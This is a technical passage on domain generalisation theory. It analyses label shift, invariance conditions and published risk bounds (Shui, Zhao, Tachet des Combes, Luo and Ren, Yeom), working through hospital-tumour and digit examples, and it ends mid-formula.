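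The constant comes from the proof. With uniform frequencies, $S_i(y\mid z)$ is the density of class $y$ at $z$ divided by the sum of all the class densities at $z$. Replacing source $i$'s denominator with source $j$'s changes this ratio by at most $C_1|\mathcal Y|\kappa$, and then replacing the numerator changes it by at most $C_1\kappa$. In the hospital example, the two class probabilities sum to 1 at either value of $z$, so $C_1=1$ and $C^+=3$. For Gaussian features on the whole line, however, the summed density comes arbitrarily close to zero, so $C_1$ is infinite and the lemma does not bound how much $S(y\mid z)$ can differ between imperfectly matched sources.

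A short calculation avoids the constant by averaging over the inputs of source $i$ instead of integrating over all feature values. Start from

$$S_i(z)\,[S_i(y\mid z)-S_j(y\mid z)]=[S_i(z,y)-S_j(z,y)]+S_j(y\mid z)\,[S_j(z)-S_i(z)].$$

Take absolute values, sum over the classes and integrate. With equal class frequencies, each of the two terms on the right contributes at most $2\kappa$ (now with the factor ½ in the definition of $\kappa$), so

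$$\mathbb E_{z\sim S_i}\,d_{TV}\big(S_i(y\mid z),S_j(y\mid z)\big)\le 2\kappa .$$

This holds for any common frequencies and for Gaussian features too.

Class frequencies don't affect label-conditional invariance when the features separate the classes perfectly. Each feature value then occurs in only one class, so $S_i(y\mid z)$ is 0 or 1 however rare that class is. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove a related result for a source and a target that share their class-wise feature distributions: some classifier makes no errors in either environment if the classes don't overlap in feature space, and otherwise every classifier makes errors in both.

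Most features lie somewhere in between. Li and colleagues argue that the probability of a label given the features is usually not very sensitive to class frequencies when the features correlate strongly with the label. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows how sensitive it is:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid z)}{P(y=0\mid z)}=\frac{p(z\mid 1)}{p(z\mid 0)}\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

In the hospital example, the first ratio on the right is $0.8/0.2=4$ at $z=1$. If tumours fall from 50% of images to 10%, the probability of a tumour given $z=1$ falls from 0.80 to 0.31. For a better feature, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 99 and the same change lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.92.

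### One feature at three tumour rates

Equal label frequencies across the sources do not prevent a different frequency at test time. If $z=1$ has probability 0.8 for tumours and 0.2 for healthy tissue in every hospital, including the new one, then the source matching gap and the test mismatch are both zero. Training cannot ensure this, because the test mismatch is zero only if the invariance also holds in the test environment.

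| Tumour frequency | P(tumour given z = 1) | P(tumour given z = 0) | Classifier with lowest plain risk | Its error | Error of "answer z" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | answer z | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.03 | always "healthy" | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.69 | always "tumour" | 10% | 20% |

If 10% of the images at every source hospital contain a tumour, all three invariances hold exactly among those hospitals. A classifier that minimises plain risk still labels every image "healthy", because the probability of a tumour is only 0.31 even when $z=1$. Its error is 10% in training and 90% at a hospital where 90% of the images contain a tumour. Predicting $z$ gives an error of 20% at every hospital, because it misclassifies 20% of each class.

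The feature works equally well in every hospital here, and the fault lies in the classifier fitted to it. Balanced error reveals the fault during training: it is 50% for the constant answer and 20% for "answer $z$", at any tumour frequency. A developer who gives the classes equal total weight in the training loss would therefore get the second rule. In general, a classifier with error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ on the two classes has plain risk

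$$R=(1-\pi_1)\,e_0+\pi_1\,e_1,$$

which never exceeds the worst-class error, the larger of $e_0$ and $e_1$.

But equal weighting minimises the average class error, and the largest class error can be up to $|\mathcal Y|$ times that average. A classifier that misses 30% of tumours and makes no mistakes on healthy tissue has a balanced error of 15%, which is better than "answer $z$". At the hospital with 90% tumours, its error is 27%, which is worse.

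Balancing also makes predictions worse where the label frequencies stay the same. At a hospital with 10% tumours, "answer $z$" makes twice as many errors as always answering "no tumour". A model trained on balanced data would also output a tumour probability of 0.80 at $z=1$, when the true value is 0.31. If the developer knows the new frequency, they can correct this with the odds formula, which changes the odds from 4 to $4/9$, a probability of 0.31.

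### Marginal matching under label shift

Label shift, a change in class frequencies between environments, creates a conflict for methods that match marginal distributions. Take two sources with the same class-wise feature distributions, and let $\pi^i$ and $\pi^j$ be their frequencies of class 1. Then

$$S_i(z)-S_j(z)=(\pi^i-\pi^j)\,\big[p(z\mid 1)-p(z\mid 0)\big].$$

When the frequencies are unequal, this difference is zero everywhere only if the features have the same distribution in both classes, which would make them useless for the diagnosis. For hospitals A and B, the difference at $z=1$ is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, the gap between 0.50 and 0.26 in the first table.

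Luo and Ren prove the conflict for any number of classes. Under label shift, no representation has both marginal and feature-conditional invariance if the class-wise distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. This condition matters when there are three or more classes. If the features of class 3 are an even mixture of those of classes 1 and 2, class 3 can become rarer and the other two more common by equal amounts without changing the marginal distribution.

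Under label shift, any classifier that uses a marginally invariant representation must make errors. Suppose class 1 makes up 10% of the source environment and 90% of the test environment, and the features have the same marginal distribution in both. Any classifier using these features predicts class 1 for the same share $a$ of inputs in both environments. It must err on at least $|a-0.1|$ of the source inputs and $|0.9-a|$ of the test inputs, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. If the source error is zero, then $a=0.1$ and the test error is at least 80%.

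Shui and colleagues use the same frequencies to illustrate this problem, but the published text gives the test error as "at most 0.2", a figure that fits accuracy instead. The classifier predicts class 1 for 10% of the test inputs, while 90% belong to that class. It can therefore be right on at most 20% of the inputs, made up of the 10% it assigns to class 1 and the 10% that belong to class 0.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the combined error. Let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the label frequencies are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

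$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(S(y),T(y)\big)-d_{JS}\big(S(z),T(z)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted test labels, and then to the true test labels. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true source and test label frequencies is at most the sum of these three steps. The middle step is at most the distance between the feature distributions, because the same classifier acts on both. Each outer step is at most the square root of the error in its environment.

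For frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9 the divergence is $1-0.469=0.531$. Under perfect marginal invariance the bound is half of this, about 0.27, against 0.8 from the direct count. Part of the loss occurs in the last line of the proof. With zero source error, the line before it already gives $R_T\ge0.53$, and the final inequality halves this to cover every division of the error between the environments. Taking the same three steps with total variation distance gives

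$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ d_{TV}\big(S(y),T(y)\big)-d_{TV}\big(S(z),T(z)\big),$$

which equals 0.8 here. Zhao and colleagues point out that their bound is not necessarily tight. For their own folding example it is zero, because both environments have equal label frequencies, although the two errors add up to 1. Balancing the labels therefore removes one cause of failure in marginal matching and leaves others in place.

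Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. They used three sets of digit images. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The frequency of each digit differs across the three sets. In four adaptation tasks, they trained a small network with the domain-adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, which matches marginal distributions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, within ten iterations, and then declined gradually while accuracy on the source kept rising.

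Such a decline could have causes other than label frequencies, such as a mapping that folds one digit's images onto another's. Two further experiments changed the frequencies deliberately. In one, the researchers removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST source and kept all of USPS as the target. In the other, they restricted the task to zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from the source. The decline was stronger in both, as the theory predicts.

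More direct evidence comes from Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, who corrected the frequencies and left the rest of the method alone. They multiplied each source image's term in the discriminator's loss by

$$w_y=\frac{T(y)}{S(y)},$$

so that the discriminator compared the target with a source reweighted to the target's frequencies. For the test they kept only 30% of the source images from the first half of the digit classes. The table gives average target accuracy over transfers between MNIST and USPS in both directions, with the true weights.

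| Training method | Original digits | Source with unbalanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.17% | 75.67% |
| Marginal matching | 93.15% | 83.24% |
| Weights in the classification loss only | 93.27% | 84.52% |
| Weights in the discriminator's loss only | 95.31% | 94.41% |

Unbalancing the source lowered the accuracy of marginal matching by about 10 points, and weighting the discriminator's loss restored all of them. Weighting the classification loss made little difference, so the harm came mainly from matching the wrong mixture of classes. The unweighted method merged classes that were more common in the target with classes that were less common there. If anything, the table understates the harm, because it reports the best test accuracy reached during each run, which leaves out the later decline. In another 100 tasks with randomly chosen subsets of the digits, weights estimated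 during training improved on the unweighted method every time, and the improvement tended to grow with the divergence between the label frequencies.

### Generalised label shift

These corrections rely on an assumption that Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalised label shift. A representation satisfies it if

$$S(z\mid y)=T(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every class }y,$$

with no condition on the class frequencies. In the vocabulary used here, the test mismatch is zero. Ordinary label shift makes the same demand of the raw inputs, which fails as soon as the new hospital uses another stain. The generalised version can hold for features that ignore the stain. It also holds for the true labels themselves, if the input determines them.

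Two theorems describe what follows for plain risk. Tachet des Combes and colleagues state both in terms of a "balanced error rate", which they define as the largest error rate of any class. This is the worst-class error, written here as $\mathrm{WCE}$, and differs from the average that Shui and colleagues use under the same name. For $k$ classes and any classifier,

$$|R_S-R_T|\ \le\ \|S(y)-T(y)\|_1\,\mathrm{WCE}_S+2(k-1)\,\Delta .$$

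The first factor is the sum of the absolute changes in class frequency. $\Delta$ is the largest change, between source and test, in the probability that the classifier gives a particular wrong answer to images of a particular class. Under generalised label shift $\Delta=0$, and the second theorem gives

$$R_S+R_T\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{WCE}_S .$$

The source and test risks add up to at most twice the worst-class error, because each risk is a weighted average of class-wise error rates that are the same in both environments. This bound can fail if the balanced error replaces the worst-class error. If tumours make up 60% of the source environment and 90% of the test environment, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has a risk of 0.6 on the source and 0.9 on the test. These add up to 1.5, while twice its balanced error is only 1.

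In the example with tumour frequencies of 10% and 90%, the summed change in frequency is $0.8+0.8=1.6$.

| | Always "healthy" | Answer z |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class error | 1 | 0.2 |
| Upper bound on the difference in risk | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Actual difference | 0.8 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the sum of risks | 2 | 0.4 |
| Actual sum | 1 | 0.4 |

For the constant answer both bounds are empty, since no difference between two error rates can exceed 1 and no sum can exceed 2. For "answer $z$" the bound on the sum is exact. The bound on the difference is loose because it ignores how the errors are distributed over the classes. For two classes under generalised label shift, the exact difference is

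$$|R_S-R_T|=|\pi_S-\pi_T|\cdot|e_1-e_0|,$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the frequencies of class 1. A change in class frequencies therefore alters the risk only to the extent that the classifier's errors are uneven.

When the class-wise feature distributions change, the bound depends on $\Delta$, and measuring $\Delta$ requires labelled test data, as measuring the test mismatch does. A classifier that uses only the colour in the coloured-digit example has $\Delta=0.8$, and its error rises by 0.8 although the label frequencies stay the same. The factor $2(k-1)$ also makes the bound weak when there are many classes. With 65 classes, $\Delta=0.01$ gives a bound above 1. Luo and Ren derive an alternative whose second term uses the total variation distance between feature distributions, averaged over the classes, without a factor that grows with $k$. However, their term for label frequencies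 no longer shrinks when the classifier has low source error.

Luo and Ren also prove that a feature map alone cannot correct label shift, because it does not change the label frequencies. Under generalised label shift, the weights $w_y$ correct these frequencies, so the reweighted source has the same joint distribution of features and labels as the test environment, and every classifier has the same risk in both. In the example, the weights are 9 for tumours and $1/9$ for healthy tissue. The weighted source risk is 90% for "always healthy", 20% for "answer $z$" and 10% for "always tumour", the same as at the new hospital.

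However, the weights depend on the class frequencies in the test data. In domain adaptation, we can estimate these from unlabelled target images. If 74% of the images at the new hospital have $z=1$, the tumour frequency $\pi$ must satisfy $0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.74$, so $\pi=0.9$. Tachet des Combes and colleagues do the same for many classes, using the classifier's error pattern on the source and how often it predicts each class on the target. Domain generalisation provides no target images for this estimate, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave that setting to future work.

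The estimate also fails if the feature behaves differently at the new hospital. Suppose that only 60% of tumours there have $z=1$. The share of images with $z=1$ is then $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.2=0.56$, and the same equation gives a tumour frequency of 60% instead of 90%. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, raise this objection to the method and report that it breaks down in practice when the class-wise distributions differ too much. In their own bound on target error, one term grows with the largest value, over classes and features, of

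$$\frac{T(y)}{S(y)}\cdot\frac{T(z\mid y)}{S(z\mid y)} .$$

Reweighting the source sets the first ratio to 1. It does not affect the second, which a method has to reduce by changing the representation.

### What resampling leaves unchanged

Because the source data is labelled, a developer can balance the classes in each source exactly. Shui and colleagues recommend resampling each source to uniform class frequencies, which meets the condition of their lemma. In hospital B, this means drawing each tumour image with weight $0.5/0.1=5$ and each healthy image with weight $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$.

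Balancing the labels makes a discriminator's accuracy easier to interpret. Shui and colleagues' experiments use a single discriminator that receives both the features and the label. For hospitals A and B, it can identify the hospital 70% of the time from the label alone, by answering A for tumours and B for healthy tissue, even when feature-conditional invariance is exact. After resampling, the best possible accuracy under exact invariance is 50%, so higher accuracy on fresh data indicates a real mismatch.

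Resampling changes the source distribution from $S_i(x\mid y)\,S_i(y)$ to

$$S_i'(x,y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\,S_i(x\mid y).$$

Resampling to balance the labels does not change the distribution of inputs within each class, $S_i(x\mid y)$. For a given representation and classifier, the balanced error, the source matching gap $\kappa$ and the test mismatch also stay the same, because all three are computed class by class. The hoped-for guarantee involves only balanced errors and $\kappa$, so resampling cannot make it true. It can only change which representation and classifier the training procedure selects.

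For the same reason, balancing the labels cannot remove any counterexample based on the features. For instance, the compensating stain shifts give 62.5% accuracy even though the classes are already equally frequent. Resampling also adds no information about a rare class. Hospital B still has only 100 different tumour images, however often training repeats them, and a hospital with no tumour images has none to resample.

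A developer who knows which feature is spurious can resample by class and feature together. For coloured digits whose colour matches the label 90% of the time, giving each combination of colour and label equal weight would make colour useless as a predictor. This does change $S_i(x\mid y)$, but it requires a record of every image's colour. It also fails when the colour matches the label in every source image, because the sources contain no examples of the other combinations.

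## What do the proved bounds on test risk establish?

Even when $\kappa=0$, test error can exceed source error by as much as the test mismatch, which no one can measure during training. Shui and colleagues therefore start from the raw inputs. They assume that, for each class, the test environment lies within an input distance $\epsilon$ of at least one source, and they work out how much of that distance can remain after the inputs are mapped to features.

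Their representation may be random, so that an input $x$ gives features $z$ with distribution $\Phi(z\mid x)$. An ordinary network is the special case in which this distribution puts all its probability on the single value $\phi(x)$. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart the map can send two inputs:

$$\alpha(\Phi)=\sup_{x,x'}\,d_{TV}\big(\Phi(\cdot\mid x),\Phi(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is 0 if the map ignores its input, and 1 if some two inputs can never produce the same feature value. A map that transmits one bit and flips it with probability 0.1 has $\alpha=0.8$, because its two inputs give the output 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which differ by 0.8.

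For any loss between 0 and 1, the theorem is

$$\mathrm{BER}_T\ \le\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{BER}_{S_i}+\kappa+\alpha(\Phi)\,\epsilon .$$

### The proof

Fix a class $y$, and let $e_D(y)$ be the expected loss on that class in environment $D$. Let $S^*$ be the source nearest to the test environment $T$ for this class, measured on raw inputs. The argument relates $T$ to $S^*$, and then $S^*$ to the average source.

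1. The limit derived earlier from the test mismatch holds for each class separately: $e_T(y)\le e_{S^*}(y)+d_{TV}(T(z\mid y),S^*(z\mid y))$.
2. Between two sources, the same limit gives $e_{S^*}(y)\le e_{S_i}(y)+\kappa$ for every source $S_i$. Averaging over the sources gives $e_{S^*}(y)\le\frac1m\sum_i e_{S_i}(y)+\kappa$.
3. The random map shrinks distances by at least the factor $\alpha$, so $d_{TV}(T(z\mid y),S^*(z\mid y))\le\alpha\,d_{TV}(T(x\mid y),S^*(x\mid y))\le\alpha\epsilon$.

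Substituting the last two inequalities into the first and averaging over the classes gives the theorem.

The shrinking step relies on a property used throughout *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018). Two distributions are within total variation distance $t$ exactly when one can draw a pair of values, one from each, that differ with probability at most $t$. One can therefore draw a test input and a source input of class $y$ that differ with probability at most $\epsilon$. When the inputs are equal, they can be given the same features. When they differ, the definition of $\alpha$ allows a draw in which their features differ with probability at most $\alpha$. The features therefore differ with probability at most $\alpha\epsilon$ overall. The factor cannot be smaller in general, because $\alpha$ is the largest ratio of output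 distance to input distance over all pairs of distributions. Dobrushin showed this in 1956, as Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) recount in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*.

(These steps use the total variation distance with the factor ½. Under the published definition without it, $\kappa$ doubles and $\alpha\epsilon$ quadruples, so the theorem remains true but is looser.)

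| Term | What determines it | What a developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Mean source balanced error | Classifier, representation and sources | Labelled source data give an estimate |
| $\kappa$ | Representation and sources | Source data give a lower estimate |
| $\alpha$ | The random map alone | Computable in principle, without data |
| $\epsilon$ | Test environment and sources | Nothing, before test data arrive |

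The estimate of $\kappa$ is a lower bound because a weak discriminator can miss differences. If a discriminator is right with probability $a$ on equally many images from two hospitals, the distance is at least $2a-1$.

Shui and colleagues conclude from the theorem that zero source error and $\kappa=0$ are not enough to guarantee low test risk, and that training should also keep $\alpha$ small, which they interpret as smoothness. The counterexamples confirm the first conclusion, but the second does not follow from the bound, as a few short calculations show.

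### Ordinary networks have a coefficient of 1

Suppose $\phi$ is deterministic and sends two inputs to different feature values. All the probability for one input then sits on one value, and all the probability for the other sits elsewhere. The distance between them is 1, so $\alpha=1$. Any deterministic map that isn't constant has this coefficient, however gently it varies. The theorem becomes

$$\mathrm{BER}_T\le\frac1m\sum_i\mathrm{BER}_{S_i}+\kappa+\epsilon,$$

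and the last term no longer depends on the representation. The over-matched fold attains this bound, and the continuous fold that halves its error has exactly the same bound.

In the coloured digits example, the right-hand side of the bound helps little in choosing between features. Let colour match the label in 90% of images in both sources and in 10% of test images. Within each class, the source and test environments differ only in how often each colour occurs, so $\epsilon=0.8$.

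| Classifier | Source error | $\kappa$ | $\epsilon$ | Upper bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.25 |

Choosing the classifier with the smaller bound selects the one that relies on colour, which fails at test time. The bound equals that classifier's test risk but is vacuous for the classifier that works.

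### The matching term is unnecessary

The quantity $\kappa$ enters the proof only in the second step, where it limits the error on the nearest source. A developer doesn't know which source that will be, but has labelled data from all of them and can take the worst case for each class. Leaving out the averaging gives

$$\mathrm{BER}_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y\max_i e_{S_i}(y)+\alpha\epsilon .$$

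This bound is never looser than the original, because for each class the largest source error exceeds the mean source error by at most $\kappa$. It also holds without invariance. If the classifier makes no errors on any source, the first term is zero and the bound is $\alpha\epsilon$, however well the sources' features match.

In the example with compensating stains from Mahajan and colleagues, the flawed feature $x_1$ has $\kappa=0$ and the stable feature $x_1-x_2$ has $\kappa=0.5$. Because both allow zero source error, the original theorem gives the stable feature an upper bound that is 0.5 higher, even though the stable feature makes no test errors and the flawed one makes many. Without $\kappa$, the two bounds are equal. They are also uninformative, because the test environment has a background value found in neither source, which makes $\epsilon=1$.

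A penalty on $\kappa$ may still steer training towards a representation with a smaller test mismatch, so this calculation doesn't prove that matching is useless. But the theorem doesn't establish that effect, because its third term depends on $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, and $\kappa$ affects neither.

### Lowering the coefficient raises source error

A random map can have $\alpha<1$, but then it also blurs the difference between the classes. Take two classes and 0–1 loss, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the error rates on one source. Then

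$$e_0+e_1=1-\big[\Pr(h=1\mid y=1)-\Pr(h=1\mid y=0)\big]\ \ge\ 1-d_{TV}\big(S(z\mid 1),S(z\mid 0)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The last inequality applies the shrinking step to the two classes, whose inputs are at most a distance of 1 apart. Every source therefore has a balanced error of at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. Put this into the theorem, and its right-hand side is at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha\epsilon=(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12+\alpha\cdot\epsilon .$$

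This is a weighted average of ½ and $\epsilon$, so it can't fall below the smaller of the two.

| $\alpha$ | Lowest possible bound if $\epsilon=0.1$ | Lowest possible bound if $\epsilon=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the test environment is close to a source, the deterministic map in the top row allows the lowest bound, and adding noise raises it. When the test environment is far away, lowering $\alpha$ lowers the bound, but only towards 50%, an error rate that a classifier can achieve in every environment by ignoring its input. With $k$ classes, the same argument gives a source error of at least $(1-\alpha)(k-1)/k$, and the limit is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $(k-1)/k$.

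Shui and colleagues note that a constant representation, the extreme case of the trade-off, has $\alpha=0$ and a large source error. The calculation shows that no choice of $\alpha$ yields a guarantee better than both $\epsilon$ and guessing.

### Gaussian noise and the factor d

To connect $\alpha$ with smoothness in the usual sense, Shui and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the features. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between its inputs. Their Lemma 2 assumes that $\phi$ has this property, that the features follow $\mathcal N(\phi(x),\sigma^2 I_d)$ in $d$ dimensions, and that no two inputs are more than $B$ apart. It then states

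$$\alpha\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\Big(1-\exp\Big(-\frac{L^2B^2}{8d\sigma^2}\Big)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The proof uses the Hellinger distance $H$, another distance between distributions, which satisfies $d_{TV}\le\sqrt2\,H$. Shui and colleagues cite Devroye and colleagues for the calculation. The formula there for two Gaussians with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$ is

$$H^2=1-\frac{\det(\Sigma_1)^{1/4}\det(\Sigma_2)^{1/4}}{\det\big(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\big)^{1/2}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac18(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\mathsf T}\Big(\tfrac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\Big)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\Big).$$

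With $\Sigma_1=\Sigma_2=\sigma^2I_d$, the determinants cancel and the exponent is $-\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2/(8\sigma^2)$. The factor of $d$ in the lemma is an error, and it makes the stated limit too small.

The lemma as printed is false in more than a few dimensions. Devroye and colleagues also give the exact total variation distance between Gaussians with equal covariance, which here is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|/(2\sigma)$ of zero. If $d=100$, the inputs lie in a ball of diameter $2\sigma$, and $\phi(x)=x$, then $L=1$ and inputs at opposite ends of the ball give features at a total variation distance of 0.68. The printed lemma's upper bound is 0.10. Without the $d$, the bound is 0.89, which is correct but not tight.

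Removing the factor corrects the lemma, but the corrected limit is informative only for representations that misclassify at least 12% of source inputs. The limit exceeds 1 once $LB$ is more than about $2.35\sigma$. Below that value, the exact formula gives $\alpha<0.76$, so by the previous calculation the source error for two classes is above 12%. The exact formula works at any spread, but a balanced source error of 1% requires $\alpha\ge0.98$, so some class features must have means at least 4.65 noise standard deviations apart.

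Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels*, give the same exact coefficient for a bounded signal with Gaussian noise. They also note that it rises to 1 when only the signal's moments are bounded. The noise then still brings any two different distributions closer together, but no single factor below 1 works for every pair.

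Shui and colleagues suggest treating an ordinary network as a random map with very small variance. But as $\sigma$ shrinks with $\phi$ fixed, $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the lemma stops limiting anything. Another problem is that dividing every feature by 10 and having the classifier multiply its input by 10 reduces $L$, the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$, tenfold without changing any predictions. A useful notion of smoothness therefore has to cover the classifier as well as the representation.

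### Where smoothness can help

Total variation distance ignores how far inputs move. If a class occupies an interval of width 0.1 and a new scanner shifts every value by 0.2, the old and new distributions don't overlap and $\epsilon=1$. A shift of 200 also gives $\epsilon=1$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is similarly crude, since it depends only on the two inputs that the map separates most, even if those inputs are far apart.

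The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the movement into account. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf\ \mathbb E\,\|X-X'\|,$$

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing a variable $X$ with distribution $P$ and a variable $X'$ with distribution $Q$. For a pure shift it equals the length of the shift.

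Now let the loss, as a function of the raw input, be $K$-Lipschitz for each class. Write $g_y(x)=\ell(h(\phi(x)),y)$. For any pairing,

$$\big|\mathbb E_P\,g_y-\mathbb E_Q\,g_y\big|\le\mathbb E\,|g_y(X)-g_y(X')|\le K\,\mathbb E\,\|X-X'\| ,$$

and choosing the best pairing gives at most $K\,W_1(P,Q)$. Applied class by class, with any choice of source for each class, this yields

$$\mathrm{BER}_T\ \le\ \frac1{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y\min_i\Big[e_{S_i}(y)+K\,W_1\big(T(x\mid y),S_i(x\mid y)\big)\Big].$$

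Suppose that in the sources all inputs of class 0 lie at or below −1 and all inputs of class 1 lie at or above 1, leaving a gap of 2 between the classes. Let the classifier's score rise linearly from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1 and stay constant outside that range. The loss on a class 0 input is its score, and the loss on a class 1 input is one minus its score. This loss is zero on every source input and its slope is never steeper than ½, so $K=½$. If each class shifts by 0.2 in the test environment, the expected loss is at most $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. It is exactly 0.1 when all inputs start at −1 or 1 and move into the gap. The total variation bound can be 1 for the same shift.

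This bound applies to the graded loss, not to the error rate of a yes-or-no answer. The 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite $K$. But if the classifier answers 1 whenever the score is above ½, every error has a graded loss of at least ½, so the error rate is at most 0.2. Here the error rate is zero, because no input moves the full distance of 1 to the boundary.

This smoothness restricts the classifier where the sources have no data. Without it, redefining $\phi$ on an empty region could send every new image to the wrong class and leave source error and $\kappa$ unchanged. With a $K$-Lipschitz loss, an image at distance $r$ from a source image of its own class that has zero loss has a loss of at most $Kr$. This bound rules out the harmful redefinition near the source images but not far from them.

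The guarantee still depends on the unseen environment through $W_1$, and its strength depends on how large the shift is compared with the distance between classes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a new scanner changes each by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 7.8. The bound is then informative only if $K$ is below 0.13, and a classifier with zero loss on the sources can have such a small $K$ only if images of different classes are at least 7.8 apart. In the compensating-stain example, the classes come within 1 of each other and class 1 moves by at least 2.2, so the bound exceeds 1 for every classifier with zero source loss, including the correct one.

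Shui and colleagues put smoothness into practice by penalising the derivatives of $\phi$ at artificial inputs, which they make by mixing one input from each source (a later section covers the experiments). This penalty covers the region between the sources, and it leaves out the classifier. Their own analysis of data augmentation shows why the classifier matters. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and logistic loss, they approximate the loss on mixed inputs $\tilde x$ by the loss at the average feature plus a term of at most

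$$\frac{L^2\|w\|^2}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde x).$$

The product $L\|w\|$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the raw input, and it stays the same when $\phi$ shrinks and $w$ grows by the same factor.

### A bound for joint shifts in labels and features

The bounds so far concern balanced error. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound plain risk when class frequencies and class-wise features change together. Let $M$ be a mixture of some environments and $Q$ another environment. If the loss is $L_\ell$-Lipschitz as a function of the features, then

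$$R_Q\le R_M+\sum_y|Q(y)-M(y)|\,e_M(y)+L_\ell\sum_yQ(y)\,W_1\big(Q(z\mid y),M(z\mid y)\big).$$

The proof adds and subtracts the risk that $Q$ would have with its own class frequencies but $M$'s error on each class:

$$R_Q-R_M=\sum_y[Q(y)-M(y)]\,e_M(y)+\sum_yQ(y)\,[e_Q(y)-e_M(y)].$$

Absolute values bound the first sum, and the Wasserstein argument, now in feature space, bounds the second.

In the example where the tumour frequency rises from 10% to 90% and the features stay the same, the frequency term is 0.8 for the constant answer "healthy". The bound is then $0.1+0.8=0.9$, which is the exact test risk. For "answer $z$", the term is $0.8\times0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.32$, so the bound is 0.52, while the true test risk is 0.20. The bound is loose here because it uses the absolute values of the two frequency changes, whose effects cancel when the classes have equal error rates. Like the theorem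 of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, this bound multiplies changes in frequency by class errors, but it uses each class's own error instead of the worst one.

If $Q$ is the unseen environment $T$, both added terms depend on $T$. The frequency term contains $T(y)$, and the feature term contains $T(y)$ and $T(z\mid y)$. Zero source loss removes the frequency term, whatever the new class frequencies are, but not the feature term, which corresponds to the test mismatch.

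Yeom and colleagues make the terms measurable by letting each source play $Q$ in turn, with the remaining sources as $M$. For training they replace the Wasserstein term with an alignment loss. This loss is low when an image's features lie close to the average features of its class in the other sources and far from the averages of other classes. Their theorem is

$$\sum_yQ(y)\,W_1\big(Q(z\mid y),M(z\mid y)\big)\ \le\ \mathcal L_{DA}+C_{scat}+R,$$

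where $\mathcal L_{DA}$ is the expected alignment loss, $C_{scat}$ is the average spread of the features around their class averages, and $R$ is the diameter of the feature space. But no two distributions in a space of diameter $R$ can be further apart than $R$. Since $\mathcal L_{DA}$ as defined in the theorem and $C_{scat}$ are never negative, the inequality holds for every representation and gives no information about the left-hand side.

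The proof loses the information in its last line. It first derives a limit with $-\log N$ on the right, where $N$ is the number of class averages in the comparison, and then drops that term for simplicity. Suppose there are three other sources and 65 classes, so that $N=195$. Let the features have length 1, the class averages of different classes be at right angles, and every image sit exactly on its class average. The alignment loss is then

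$$\log\big(3+192\,e^{-\sqrt2}\big)\approx3.91 .$$

With $R=2$, the published limit is 5.91. Keeping $-\log195\approx-5.27$ lowers it to 0.63, which is informative, although the true distance is zero.

For an arbitrary unseen environment, Yeom and colleagues prove

$$R_T\le\sum_i\pi_i R_{S_i}+L_\ell\,W_1\Big(T,\sum_i\pi_iS_i\Big)$$

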